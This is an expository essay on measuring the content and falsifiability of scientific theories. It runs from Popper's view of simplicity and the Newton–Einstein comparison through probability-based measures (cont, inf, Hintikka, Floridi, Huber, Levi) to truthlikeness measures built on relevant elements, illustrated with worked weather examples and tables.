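Popper thought the argument failed because it considered only the observations that agree with a curve, and not those that could refute it. Three points can refute the claim that the data lie on some straight line, while more complicated families of curves take more points to refute. He proposed that simplicity, in the sense that matters to science, is degree of falsifiability. He thought scientists should value simple theories "because they tell us more" and because they are easier to test. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already measured simplicity by the number of parameters in 1921, but they thought simpler laws were more probable, while Popper thought they were less probable.

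A similar explanation accounts for why Euclid's geometry seems simpler than its rivals. If we measure the angles of a triangle made of light rays, any significant deviation from a sum of 180 degrees refutes the claim that space is Euclidean. A rival geometry with a given negative curvature is compatible with any sum up to 180 degrees until we also measure the size of the triangle. Popper concluded that the Euclidean hypothesis is easier to refute because refuting it takes fewer measurements.

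Two laws with the same number of parameters may not be equally simple, however. Straight lines have two parameters, and so do circles through one given point and conics through three given points. But "the planet moves in a conic through these three points" is a less simple law than "the planet moves in a straight line". It has only two parameters because three observations are already built into it. Popper therefore distinguished reducing the number of parameters by choosing a more specific shape from reducing it by adding data. His test was whether the definition of the curves stays the same when we move or rotate the axes. Moving the axes leaves the definition of "all circles" unchanged but changes that of "all circles through this point", because the point gets new coordinates.

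This test fits geometrical claims, but not every graph shows a shape in space. If a curve relates air pressure to height above sea level, rotating the axes makes no sense because they measure different quantities. A logarithmic law relating the two can have a single parameter, but Popper counted five for the same curve treated as a shape that can have any size and lie anywhere in the plane. The dimension of a curve therefore depends on what the graph represents.

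In 1967 Popper turned dimension into a numerical measure of content, 1/(*d* + 1), which gives a straight line 1/3, a circle 1/4 and a conic 1/6. He had also allowed 1/*d* as a measure of simplicity, which gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 for the same curves. Both formulas rank the curves in the same order, but the straight line scores twice as high as the conic on the first and two and a half times as high on the second. Since there is no reason to prefer either formula, only the order is meaningful.

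### Newton and Einstein

Popper came to see the growth of science as growth in the content of its theories. Physicists had replaced Newton's theory of gravitation with Einstein's, so he wanted Einstein's to have more content. But inclusion does not rank them, because each theory rules out an observation that the other allows. Einstein's theory implies that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc (43/3600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory implies, given the known planets. Observing the extra turning refutes Newton's theory combined with those assumptions about the planets, and observing no extra turning refutes Einstein's.

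The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1976 that this is a general problem. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, sets out the argument, which Grünbaum applied to five definitions of content that Popper had offered. For logical content it goes as follows:

1. Newton's theory follows from itself, so it belongs to its own logical content.
2. Einstein's theory is consistent and contradicts Newton's, so Newton's theory does not follow from it.
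3. The logical content of Einstein's theory therefore does not include that of Newton's. By the same argument, the content of Newton's theory does not include that of Einstein's.

We get the same result if we define content by what a theory excludes. In *Unended Quest*, Popper defined a theory's *informative content* as the set of all statements incompatible with it, and noted that Newton's and Einstein's theories each belong to the informative content of the other. He wanted to show that nobody can fully survey what a theory implies, since Newton could not have foreseen Einstein's theory. But the mutual incompatibility of the two theories also prevents us from ranking them by inclusion. Newton's theory belongs to the informative content of Einstein's theory but not to its own, and the reverse holds for Einstein's, so neither content includes the other. Miller (2023) points out in *Logical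 Content and Its Malcontents* that, in general, inclusion can compare two statements' logical contents only if one of the statements follows from the other.

Even small revisions cause this problem. As Worrall explains, the astronomers who predicted Neptune replaced the assumption that there were seven planets with the assumption that there were eight, rather than simply adding a planet to the existing theory. The old assumptions implied that nobody would ever see a planet beyond Uranus, and the new ones implied that observers would find one. Neither set rules out everything the other does, although this is the kind of change that Popper wanted to count as an increase in content. Worrall concludes that the revision increased *correct* observational content, which depends on what astronomers later saw as well as on what the theory forbids.

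### Comparing the questions that theories answer

Popper later proposed comparing theories by the questions they answer. A theory answers a question if an answer follows from it. On this view, Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's if it answers every question that Newton's does, at least as precisely, and some further questions too. This seems promising because theories that contradict each other can answer the same question. For example, a Newtonian calculation that treats light as fast particles predicts that a ray grazing the sun bends by about 0.87 seconds of arc, while Einstein's theory predicts about 1.75.

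Grünbaum argued that this proposal also fails, partly because some questions assume something that is true in only one of the theories. Newton's theory, for example, explains why a planet attracted only by the sun keeps to exactly the same ellipse, but in Einstein's theory the ellipse slowly turns, so there is nothing to explain. Conversely, "How fast do gravitational waves travel?" has an answer in Einstein's theory but not in Newton's, which has no such waves.

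We could avoid such questions by asking only whether particular statements are true. Worrall prefers roughly this approach but still agrees with Grünbaum's conclusion. The proposal then fails badly, as the following argument shows. For any statement that Einstein's theory leaves open, such as "there is life on Mars", we can ask whether it is true that either Newton's theory holds or there is life on Mars.

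1. Newton's theory implies that the combined statement is true, because it implies the first half.
2. Einstein's theory implies that Newton's theory is false. If Einstein's theory is right, the combined statement is therefore true only if there is life on Mars.
3. Einstein's theory therefore cannot answer the question unless it also settles whether there is life on Mars.

The same argument works with any other statement in place of "there is life on Mars", so Einstein's theory could answer every question that Newton's theory answers only if it answered every possible question. This holds for any two theories that contradict each other, so the method can never rank them unless one of them answers every question.

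Miller defends counting claims that combine topics such as gravitation and life on Mars as part of what a theory asserts, against the possible objection that no physicist would ask about them. "A or B" is logically equivalent to "if not B, then A", and someone who asserts A without qualification also asserts it on the condition that B is false. Philosophers who disagree have developed measures of content that exclude such combinations.

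In notes from 1972, Popper wrote that we can compare the testability of two theories only if they are meant to solve at least some of the same problems. If we choose a list of problems, such as the positions of the planets and the bending of light, the life-on-Mars argument no longer applies. But someone has to choose the list, and Popper accepted that content then depends partly on the state of science at the time. Even with a list, Einstein's theory might not rank higher. Both theories give exact numbers for the bending of light, and Einstein's advantage is that his number is correct.

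### When words change their meaning

So far we have assumed that Newton's and Einstein's theories contradict each other. The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend questioned whether we can compare such theories in this way, a problem known as *incommensurability*. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientific revolutions change the meanings of the words scientists use. For Newton, mass is conserved, while for Einstein it can be converted into energy. Newton also had no concept of events that are simultaneous for one observer but not for another, as Serious Science points out. If "mass" and "time" mean different things in the two theories, then "mass is conserved" and "mass is not conserved" may not contradict each other. Feyerabend concluded that, for some pairs of theories, we cannot even say that their contents overlap or exclude one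 another.

In a note to his chapter on testability, Popper wrote that "atom" meant something different after Rutherford, and "energy" something different after Einstein. He used this as a reason not to base a measure of content on a fixed scientific language. But these changes in meaning also make it less clear what we are comparing when we compare two theories' classes of potential falsifiers.

Popper denied, however, that theories need shared words before we can compare them. In *Unended Quest*, he pointed out that two theories can be logically equivalent even if we cannot translate their terms one by one. We can show this by translating both into a third, richer theory. For example, physicists can prove the particle and wave versions of quantum mechanics equivalent by translating both into a common mathematical language. This shows that a difference in vocabulary does not by itself rule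 out comparison, but not that a suitable richer theory always exists. Newton's and Einstein's theories, moreover, are not equivalent.

Miller points out in a related dispute that if we write out both theories of gravitation in enough detail in a common mathematical language, we can check whether Newton's theory implies that Einstein's is false. Kuhn or Feyerabend might reply that a shared symbol for mass does not guarantee a shared meaning. That is a fair objection to comparing everything the theories assert, but it is weaker for particular observations. Both theories predicted where stars near the sun would appear on photographs taken during the 1919 eclipse, and astronomers could measure the stars' positions without settling what "mass" means.

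This is a good answer to the claim that we cannot compare the theories at all, but it does not help rank them by content. If the theories do contradict each other, Grünbaum's argument applies again, and neither theory's content includes the other's.

Worrall suggests a way around both problems. According to Galileo's law, a falling body has constant acceleration. According to Newton's theory, the acceleration is GM/r², where G is a constant, M is the earth's mass and r is the body's distance from the earth's centre, so it increases as the body falls. Strictly speaking, the two contradict each other. But in a fall from the top of the Tower of Pisa, about 56 metres high, the acceleration increases by only about one part in 57,000, which Galileo could not have detected. Newton's theory therefore implies a close approximation to Galileo's law, while Galileo's law does not come close to implying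 all of Newton's theory. Worrall takes this asymmetry to show that Newton's theory has more content.

The method can also handle changes in what a theory's terms mean. Augustin Fresnel explained light as vibrations in an elastic medium, the ether, and derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory implies the same equations, but their terms refer to electric and magnetic fields rather than to moving particles of ether. According to Worrall, the change from Newton to Einstein combines the two cases, since Einstein's theory implies a close approximation to Newton's equations over a wide range of conditions, but some of the terms have different meanings.

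This probably captures much of what people mean when they call Einstein's theory more comprehensive, but it does not make the theory more falsifiable in Popper's sense. Whether a near-copy is near enough depends on how accurately we can measure. The comparison also leaves out the parts of the old theory that the new one contradicts, such as the absence of extra turning in Mercury's orbit, and those parts are potential falsifiers too. Worrall himself doubts that relativity clearly has more content than Newton's theory, as opposed to more correct content. The method doesn't help compare laws on unrelated subjects, such as the ones about swans and ravens, because neither implies even a near-copy of the other.

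## Can content be measured as improbability?

Comparing theories by implication leaves most pairs unranked, and comparing them by dimension ignores how many things a law covers. Probability seems to avoid both limits, because it can give a number to any statement. Popper noticed in 1934 that the more a theory says, the less probable it is, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, used this relation to define two measures of content. The measures work well on small examples, but in an unlimited domain they usually give every universal law the same score. They always give contradictions the highest score. They also depend on a choice of probabilities, which may reflect someone's beliefs rather than what a theory says.

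### Popper's inverse relation

"It will rain tomorrow morning" implies "it will rain tomorrow", but not the other way round. The forecast for the morning is easier to refute, since a dry morning followed by a wet afternoon would refute it but not the other. It is also less likely to come true. Popper thought that, in general, if a statement would be refuted by everything that would refute another, and by more besides, it is the more falsifiable and the less probable of the two. He called this kind of probability *logical probability*, because it depends only on the form of the statements, and he distinguished it from the probabilities used in statistics and games of chance. A tautology has a logical probability of 1 and a contradiction 0.

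This set Popper against philosophers who thought science aims at probable theories. For purely logical reasons, a theory cannot have both high probability and high content. Popper thought scientists had always chosen content over probability, as long as the theory had stood up well to tests.

At this stage, logical probability only restated the ranking by inclusion. To compare any two theories, we need an actual probability for each. We can then define a theory's content as 1 minus its probability, a formula Popper also used in a later appendix to his book.

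### Two measures of content

Carnap and the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked with simple languages that describe a fixed number of things and yes-or-no properties. They imagined a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female, and young or old. The census has 64 possible results. The statement "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" leaves four of them open and excludes the other 60. They identified the content of a statement with the possibilities it excludes, much as Popper had.

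A smaller example has three yes-or-no facts about tomorrow's weather: whether it will be hot (h), rainy (r) and windy (w). These give eight possible worlds. A function *m* gives each world a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The logical probability of a statement A, written m(A), is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. The two measures are:

cont(A) = 1 − m(A)

inf(A) = −log2 m(A)

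If every world has the weight 1/8, cont is the share of worlds that a statement excludes. Inf is measured in bits, and a statement carries one bit for each time it halves the number of open worlds.

| Statement | Worlds left open | cont | inf, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| h or not h | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| h or r | 6 | 1/4 | 0.415 |
| h | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| h and r | 2 | 3/4 | 2 |
| h and r and w | 1 | 7/8 | 3 |
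| h and not h | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

Neither measure ranks a statement below one of its consequences, because a statement is true only in worlds where its consequences are also true. Both measures can compare statements even when neither implies the other. For example, "windy" has more content than "hot or rainy", with a cont of 1/2 against 1/4. The two measures always rank statements in the same order, because inf is an increasing function of cont. They differ in how much more content they give to one statement than to another, and in when the content of two statements taken together equals the sum of their separate contents.

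The cont values of two statements add up to the value of their conjunction when no world is excluded by both. "Hot" and "rainy" both exclude the worlds that are neither hot nor rainy, so the value of "hot and rainy" is only 3/4, although their separate values add up to 1. "Hot" and "if it is hot, it is rainy" exclude no world in common, and their values of 1/2 and 1/4 add up to 3/4, the value of "hot and rainy".

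The inf values of two statements add up when the statements are independent, meaning that the truth of one does not change the probability of the other. "Hot" and "rainy" are independent and have one bit each, so "hot and rainy" has two bits.

Each measure has a consequence that seems wrong. Suppose we learn that it will be hot, then that it will be rainy, then that it will be windy, where the three are independent and each has probability 1/2. With cont, the reports add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, although the third seems to tell us as much as the first. With inf, each adds one bit.

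But with inf, two statements together can carry more than the sum of what each carries alone. "It will be hot" carries one bit. "It will be hot if and only if it is both rainy and windy" is true in four of the eight worlds, so it also carries one bit. Together they leave only the world that is hot, rainy and windy, so they carry three bits. With cont, two statements together never carry more than the sum of what each carries alone.

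Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have at least two notions of the amount of information, and that no single measure satisfies every intuition. The choice between these two notions does not affect how theories rank by falsifiability.

### Universal laws

These measures can compare laws that inclusion cannot, such as "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses". Suppose each orbit independently has a probability of 1/2 of being an ellipse and 1/4 of being a circle. The law that all eight planets move in circles then has 16 bits of content, two for each planet. The law that all heavenly bodies move in ellipses has one bit for each body, so it has more content if there are more than 16 bodies. The measures put universality and precision on a single scale, but how much each counts depends on the probabilities we assume. If the probability of a circle were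 1/16, the law about planets would have 32 bits.

The difficulty appears when the number of cases grows. The next table compares two laws about planets, using the original probabilities.

| Number of planets | cont, all in ellipses | cont, all in circles | inf, all in ellipses | inf, all in circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 10 bits | 20 bits |
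| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

In an unlimited domain, the law about circles and the law about ellipses get the same score, although the first implies the second and clearly has more content. A contradiction also gets that score.

Popper argued that logical probability cannot avoid this result. For example, in a universe with infinitely many things, the law that all swans are white implies that each thing is either white or not a swan.

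1. The law implies that the first *n* things all conform to it, so it cannot be more probable than that.
2. If each thing conforms with a probability *p* below 1, independently of the others, the first *n* all conform with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times.
3. This gets as close to 0 as we like as *n* grows. Even if *p* is 0.999, the probability that 10,000 things all conform is only about 0.00005.
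4. The law is therefore less probable than any positive number, so its probability is 0.

Giving each thing a probability of exactly 1 of satisfying "all swans are white" would keep that law's probability from being 0, but there would be equal reason to do the same for "all swans are black". The two laws together imply that there are no swans, so logic alone would make it certain that swans do not exist. Evidence does not help either, because observations with a positive probability cannot raise a law's probability from 0.

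The assumption of independence is the easiest to question. Popper defended it, arguing that a purely logical measure should not assume that one swan's colour has anything to do with another's, since that would be a hypothesis about the world. His opponents replied that we could then never learn from experience. Carnap and Bar-Hillel agreed that equal weights for all possible worlds make past cases irrelevant to future ones. For ordinary scientific purposes, they preferred weights that make a property more probable in the next case each time we observe it.

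But giving up independence does not by itself give laws a positive probability. Popper considered Pierre-Simon Laplace's assumption that every proportion of white swans among *n* swans is equally likely. There are *n* + 1 possible proportions, so the probability that all *n* are white is 1/(*n* + 1). This assumption lets us learn from experience, because after ten white swans, the next is white with probability 11/12. Yet the probability that all *n* are white goes to 0 as *n* grows. Popper pointed out that Carnap's system also allowed learning about the next case while giving universal laws a probability of 0.

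### Comparing laws that have the same score

Popper accepted that his formula gives every universal law a content of 1, but denied that all laws are equally informative. He thought content has a *fine structure* that these numbers don't capture. According to his rule, if one theory has more content than another in every finite universe above a certain size, it also has more content in an infinite universe. The law about circles has more content than the law about ellipses for any finite number of planets, so it also has more when the number is unlimited.

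The rule can also rank theories that contradict each other, which inclusion cannot do. Popper judged that "all planets move in circles" has more content than "all planets move in ellipses that are not circles", because in any large finite universe there are more ways for an orbit to be a non-circular ellipse than to be a circle.

The same reasoning connects content with dimension. If we allow only 1,000 values for each of a circle's three parameters and each of an ellipse's five, there are at most a billion circles, but up to a million times as many ellipses. The theory with fewer parameters permits fewer curves, and if all curves are equally probable, it is the less probable theory. Popper used this against Wrinch and Jeffreys, who had assigned higher probabilities to simpler laws. But the curves need not be equally probable. The probability calculus requires only that "the orbit is a circle"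 be no more probable than "the orbit is an ellipse", since circles are ellipses. Circles can therefore be more probable than all other ellipses together.

The fine structure gives only an order, so it cannot measure how much more content one law has than another. The order can also depend on how the universe grows. With the probabilities used above, "all planets move in circles" has more content than "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" if planets make up more than half of all heavenly bodies, and less if they make up less than half. Neither law specifies this proportion. Popper thought his rule covered most interesting cases, but perhaps not all.

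We could instead divide the number of bits by the number of cases. This gives one bit per orbit for ellipses and two for circles, however many orbits there are. But it ignores universality, because "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in circles" get the same score.

In the 1960s the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka built systems in which laws have a positive probability even in an infinite universe. He divided the probability first among hypotheses about which kinds of thing exist, then among the worlds that fit each hypothesis. If the only properties are being a swan and being white, there are four kinds of thing: white swans, other swans, white things that are not swans, and everything else. At least one kind must exist, which leaves 15 possible lists of existing kinds. In the simplest version, every list has a probability of 1/15.

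"All swans are white" is true on the seven lists that leave out non-white swans, so its probability is 7/15 and its cont is about 0.53. "All swans are white, and only swans are white" is true on three lists, so its cont is 0.8. The scores are no longer all 1. Evidence can also make a law more probable. If we keep finding things of the other three kinds and never find a non-white swan, the probability of "all swans are white" approaches 1.

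Hintikka's solution works mathematically, but it assumes from the start a good chance that some kinds of thing exist nowhere in an infinite universe. Popper would have called this a hypothesis about the world rather than a matter of logic. The scores also depend on the language. Adding a third property, such as being able to fly, raises the cont of "all swans are white" from 0.53 to 0.75.

### Contradictions

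"It will be hot and not hot" is true in no possible world, so it has the highest possible score on both measures. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this and remarked that a self-contradictory sentence "is too informative to be true". They wanted to measure how much a sentence says, whether or not it is true or useful, and by that standard a contradiction says the most.

Popper started from the same logic but drew the opposite conclusion, that contradictory theories are uninformative. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including "it will rain tomorrow" and "it will not rain tomorrow", so someone who accepts a contradiction has no more reason to expect rain than a dry day. A consistent theory separates the statements it contradicts from those it permits, but a contradiction permits none. Popper made consistency the first requirement for any theory. On this view, we should compare the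 content of consistent theories only.

This simple remedy is enough for a measure of falsifiability, but it requires a separate check for consistency, and no general method can do that for every theory. The logician Gottlob Frege had nearly finished publishing a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that it contained a contradiction.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi wanted the measure itself to give contradictions a score of zero. He called their high score the *Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox* and blamed it on the view that information need not be true. In 2004 he proposed basing informativeness on a statement's distance from the actual state of affairs. For a false statement that joins several claims with "and", the distance is the share of claims that are false. For a true but vague statement, it is the share of possible worlds in which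 the statement is true. Informativeness is 1 minus the square of the distance.

Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, points out that Floridi's formula does not solve the problem, because a contradiction can still score high. Suppose tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. "Hot and not hot and rainy" contains one false claim out of three, so its informativeness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. A contradiction always contains some true claim, so it never reaches the maximum distance from the truth, where the score is 0. "Not hot, not rainy and not windy" is at that distance, although it is consistent.

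Coghill proposes a new measure that gives both tautologies and contradictions a score of 0. If a statement is true and holds in m of the n worlds, its informativeness is 1 − ((m − 1)/(n − 1))². A false statement gets the same score as its denial.

Suppose the only two facts are whether tomorrow will be hot and whether it will be rainy, and that it will be both. "Hot and rainy" then scores 1, "hot" scores 8/9 and "hot or rainy" scores 5/9. Since a false statement scores the same as its denial, "not both hot and rainy" also scores 1. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If we know which guard is the liar, we learn as much from his answer as from the other guard's.

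But with a scientific theory, we usually do not know in advance whether it is false. The measure also ranks some theories below their own consequences. For example, "neither hot nor rainy" scores only 5/9, while "not both hot and rainy", which it implies, scores 1. Floridi's and Coghill's measures both require us to know the actual state of affairs, so they come closer to measuring how near a statement is to the truth. To judge how falsifiable a theory is, we need a measure we can apply before we know the result.

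### Improbable for different reasons

A theory can be improbable because it says a lot, or because it says something we have good reason to doubt. The fifth pundit's forecast that the stock index would end the year near 10,000 covered as many points as the first pundit's forecast that it would end near 5,000. Suppose a cautious investor gives the first forecast a probability of 1/10 and the fifth a probability of 1/1,000. The formula for cont then gives the first forecast a score of 0.9 and the fifth 0.999. A speculator who expects the index to double might reverse the scores, so the content of a forecast would depend on whose probabilities we use.

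Vignero and Wenmackers separate informativeness from improbability. The logical relations between theories leave much of their probability open, so people with different starting beliefs or different evidence may assign different probabilities to the same theory. Vignero and Wenmackers think improbability helps science advance only when it comes from greater informativeness.

One answer is to use weights that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Carnap and Bar-Hillel required *m* to treat all individuals alike, all properties alike, and every property like its negation. Any single yes-or-no fact then has a probability of 1/2. But many weightings satisfy these rules, and they can differ on which of two statements has more content.

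"All ten swans are white" and "the first nine swans are white and the tenth is not" each describe exactly one of the 1,024 possible results, so they seem equally precise. If all results have equal weight, each statement carries ten bits. On Laplace's assumption that every proportion of white swans is equally likely, the first statement has a probability of 1/11 and carries about 3.5 bits. The second describes one of the ten results in which exactly one swan is not white. Together these have a probability of 1/11, so the second statement has a probability of 1/110 and carries about 6.8 bits. Laplace's weights favour regular results, which lets us learn from experience but also gives a regular result less content than an irregular one. Equal weights give equally precise statements the same content, but they don't let us learn from experience. It is probably a mistake to expect one function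 to measure both how much a theory says and how strongly we should believe it.

### Judging theories by informativeness and plausibility

Huber (2007), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, argues that we want theories to be both informative and true, and that these aims conflict, because a logically stronger theory is more informative but less plausible. He therefore scores them separately. The plausibility of a theory is its probability given the evidence. Informativeness can be either of two things:

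- The probability that the theory is false, before taking the evidence into account. This is cont, calculated from a person's degrees of belief.
- The probability that the theory is false, supposing that the evidence is false. This measures how much the theory tells us about the data, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when the theory implies the data.

Suppose we have learned only that tomorrow will be hot, and the eight possible worlds have equal weights. "Rainy" and "hot and rainy" are then equally plausible, each with a probability of 1/2. But "hot and rainy" is the better theory because it is more informative about the data. It excludes every world that is not hot and so scores 1, while "rainy" excludes only half of those worlds and scores 1/2.

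Adding a theory's plausibility to its informativeness and subtracting 1 gives familiar measures of how far evidence supports the theory. When informativeness is measured relative to the data, the result is the theory's probability if the evidence is true minus its probability if the evidence is false. When it is measured by cont, the result is the theory's probability after the evidence minus its probability before. Huber concludes that the dispute over how to measure support is partly a dispute over how to measure informativeness.

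Huber also wants informativeness to count when a theory has been refuted. He writes that almost every interesting theory in physics has turned out to be false, yet we still think physics has made progress. Some measures of support give every refuted theory the same lowest score, so they cannot distinguish informative refuted theories from uninformative ones. Huber instead requires that the more informative of two theories score higher whenever it is only slightly less plausible.

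The philosopher Isaac Levi also treated informativeness as a value separate from truth. According to Huber, Levi's 1967 proposal was roughly to measure it by the probability that the theory is false given the evidence. Huber objects that this probability and the theory's plausibility always add up to 1, because a theory is either true or false, so every theory would be equally good. By 2003 Levi preferred to leave the evidence out, which gives cont again.

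Keeping two scores does not solve the problem of the pundits if we calculate both from the same beliefs. Huber's probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, so the investor who doubts that the index will double must still count the fifth forecast as more informative than the first. Levi's later work avoids this by using two probability functions, one for belief and another only for measuring information.

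For example, suppose we divide the possible closing values into 100 ranges of equal width and give each a weight of 1/100 for measuring information. The first and fifth forecasts both score 0.99 for informativeness, although the investor gives them probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000 respectively. Levi judged a theory by a weighted average of its probability and its informativeness, with at least half the weight on probability. With equal weights, the first forecast scores 0.545 and the fifth 0.4955. A tautology scores 0.5, so the first forecast is better than saying nothing and the fifth is worse. A contradiction also scores 0.5, but it scores lower than the tautology whenever probability has more than half the weight.

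This separates a forecast's content from how strongly we believe it, but someone still has to choose the second function. Levi allowed that choice to depend on what the investigator wants to know. If we instead divide the closing values into ranges of equal percentage width, the fifth forecast counts as more informative after all.

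## Can content be measured by counting what a theory says?

Measuring content as improbability requires choosing probabilities. Another approach is to add up the separate claims a theory makes. Philosophers developed this method to measure *truthlikeness*, which is how close a theory, even a false one, comes to the whole truth. Vignero and Wenmackers later proposed using it to measure informativeness. The method gives sensible scores to theories that are plain lists of simple claims. For other theories, the score can depend on which claims are true, and a theory can score lower than one of its own consequences.

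### Why counting every consequence fails

In 1963 Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false ones without having fewer true ones. He defined "more" by inclusion, so a theory has more true consequences than another if it has all of the other's true consequences and some others. He wanted to explain how science can progress from one false theory to another.

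*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* (2018), by the philosophers Gustavo Cevolani and Roberto Festa, gives an example in which two friends forecast the weather for a trip. Henry expects it to be hot, rainy and windy. Gloria expects it to be hot, dry and windy. It turns out cold, rainy and windy, so Henry has made one mistake and Gloria two. Henry's forecast seems closer to the truth, but it is not closer by Popper's definition, because it implies "it will be hot and rainy", which is false and does not follow from Gloria's.

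In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other theory.

1. Suppose A has a true consequence *t* that B lacks. Then A also implies "*f* and *t*", which is false. B does not imply this, because it does not imply *t*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
2. Suppose instead that B has a false consequence *g* that A lacks. Then B implies "if *f*, then *g*", which is true in standard logic because *f* is false. A does not imply this, because A implies *f* and would then imply *g* too. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

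A is not closer to the truth than B in either case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The compatibility of the approaches* calls this defect "the absolute worthlessness of all falsehoods", because even a tautology does at least as well as the best false theory.

Counting consequences instead of comparing them by inclusion does not help. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible worlds, and each forecast allows only one of them. A consequence of Henry's forecast must allow the same world and may allow any of the other seven, so there are 128 consequences if we count equivalent statements once. Half of them allow the actual world, so 64 are true and 64 are false. Gloria's forecast also has 64 of each, and so does "hot, dry and still", the forecast that gets everything wrong. In a language like this, every false theory has as many true consequences as false ones.

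The total number of consequences also adds nothing to the measures based on probability. A theory that excludes *e* worlds has 2 to the power of *e* consequences, so the total ranks theories exactly as cont does when all worlds have equal weight.

### Relevant elements and content parts

Both steps of the proof use artificial consequences. The first joins two consequences with "and", which counts the same claims again. The second uses "if *f*, then *g*", which is equivalent to "not *f*, or *g*", and B implies it only because B implies *g*. In 1987 the philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner proposed leaving out consequences of both kinds. In their example, as Miller reports it, a physicist whose theory predicts a solar eclipse would not count "there will be an eclipse or the sun will explode tomorrow" as a further prediction.

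Schurz and Weingartner called the consequences that remain *relevant elements*. Finding them in a language with finitely many atomic sentences (sentences without "and", "or" or "not") takes three steps:

1. List all the *literals* that follow from the theory. A literal is an atomic sentence or its negation, such as "hot" or "not hot". Also list every statement that joins literals with "or" and follows from the theory.
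2. Cross out those that are true by logic alone, such as "hot or not hot".
3. Cross out any statement that would still follow from the theory if we dropped one of its literals.

The relevant elements of "hot and rainy" are "hot" and "rainy". "Hot or windy" also follows, but step 3 removes it because "hot" follows on its own. "Hot or rainy" has only itself as a relevant element, and "hot if and only if rainy" has two, "hot or not rainy" and "rainy or not hot".

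The elements together are equivalent to the theory, and they do not depend on the theory's wording. Romero (2026), in *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, describes a problem with an earlier rule that depended on wording. The rule scored "A and B" by averaging the scores of A and B. Suppose that A and B are true and score 1, while C is false and scores 0. Then "(A and B) and C" scores 1/2, but "A and (B and C)" scores 3/4, although the two are equivalent.

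Ken Gemes proposed a similar idea, *content parts*, in 1994. A consequence is a content part of a theory if the theory has no stronger consequence that uses only the same atomic sentences. "Hot or rainy" is not a content part of "hot", because "hot" is stronger and uses no other atomic sentence. Content parts can be larger than relevant elements: "hot and rainy" is a content part of "hot, rainy and windy", but Schurz and Weingartner would split it into "hot" and "rainy". Gemes objected that if every consequence counts as content, relativity shares content with any crackpot theory, since each implies that at least one of the two is true.

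Miller, who helped to refute Popper's definition, still thinks that a theory asserts all of its consequences, and says that objections to this rest on intuition alone. On his view, "hot" asserts "hot or rainy" just as "all ravens are black" asserts that this particular raven is black. He may well be right about what a theory asserts, but someone adding up content can still leave "hot or rainy" out of the sum. Any observation that refutes "hot or rainy" also refutes "hot", so counting both would count the same risk twice.

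### How the weights work

Elements differ in strength, so a plain count would treat "hot or rainy" as equal to "hot". Schurz and Weingartner gave the elements weights in 2010, and Cevolani and Schurz revised them in 2017. Suppose the language has *n* atomic sentences, and an element has *k* literals, of which *v* are true. The weights are:

- true element: (1/n) × (v/k) × (n − k + 1)!/n!
- false element: (1/n) × (n − k + 1)!/n!

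The exclamation mark means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to the given number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. An element is true if at least one of its literals is true.

With three atomic sentences, an element with one literal always weighs 1/3. An element with two literals weighs 1/9 if both are true or both are false, and 1/18 if only one is true.

The factorials give longer elements less weight. "Hot" implies both "hot or rainy" and "hot or windy", but these two together are less informative than "hot", so their combined weight should be lower. If all three facts are true, their weights add up to 2/9, compared with 1/3 for "hot". In general, *n* − 1 such statements each get 1/*n* of the weight of "hot", so their total weight is always less than that of "hot".

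Cevolani and Schurz measure truthlikeness by adding the weights of the true elements and subtracting those of the false ones, with a factor that sets how heavily errors count. If errors count as much as successes, Henry's forecast scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and Gloria's scores −1/3, which is the ranking Popper wanted. They also define *approximate truth* as the true elements' share of the total weight, which is 2/3 for Henry's forecast and 1/3 for Gloria's. They apply these ideas to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in a book but also believes the book contains mistakes. If the book makes 200 independent claims and two are false, the book as a whole is false but its approximate truth is 0.99.

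### Content as informativeness

Vignero and Wenmackers use the same weights but add those of the false elements instead of subtracting them. They call the total the theory's content and propose it as the measure of informativeness. They say that falsifiability rises with this content, other things being equal.

The table gives the content of seven statements about hot, rainy and windy weather in two cases. It also gives cont, calculated with equal weights for all eight worlds.

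| Statement | Content if it is hot, rainy and windy | Content if it is hot, dry and windy | cont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Hot and rainy | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |
| Hot or rainy | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/4 |
| If hot, then rainy | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Hot if and only if rainy | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Hot, rainy or windy | 1/18 | 1/27 | 1/8 |

The measure works well for theories that list literals. Their content is the number of literals divided by *n*, so each independent claim adds the same amount, whereas with cont each further claim adds less than the one before. The measure needs no probabilities, so two people who disagree about how likely a forecast is will still agree on its content. It can also compare theories when neither implies the other.

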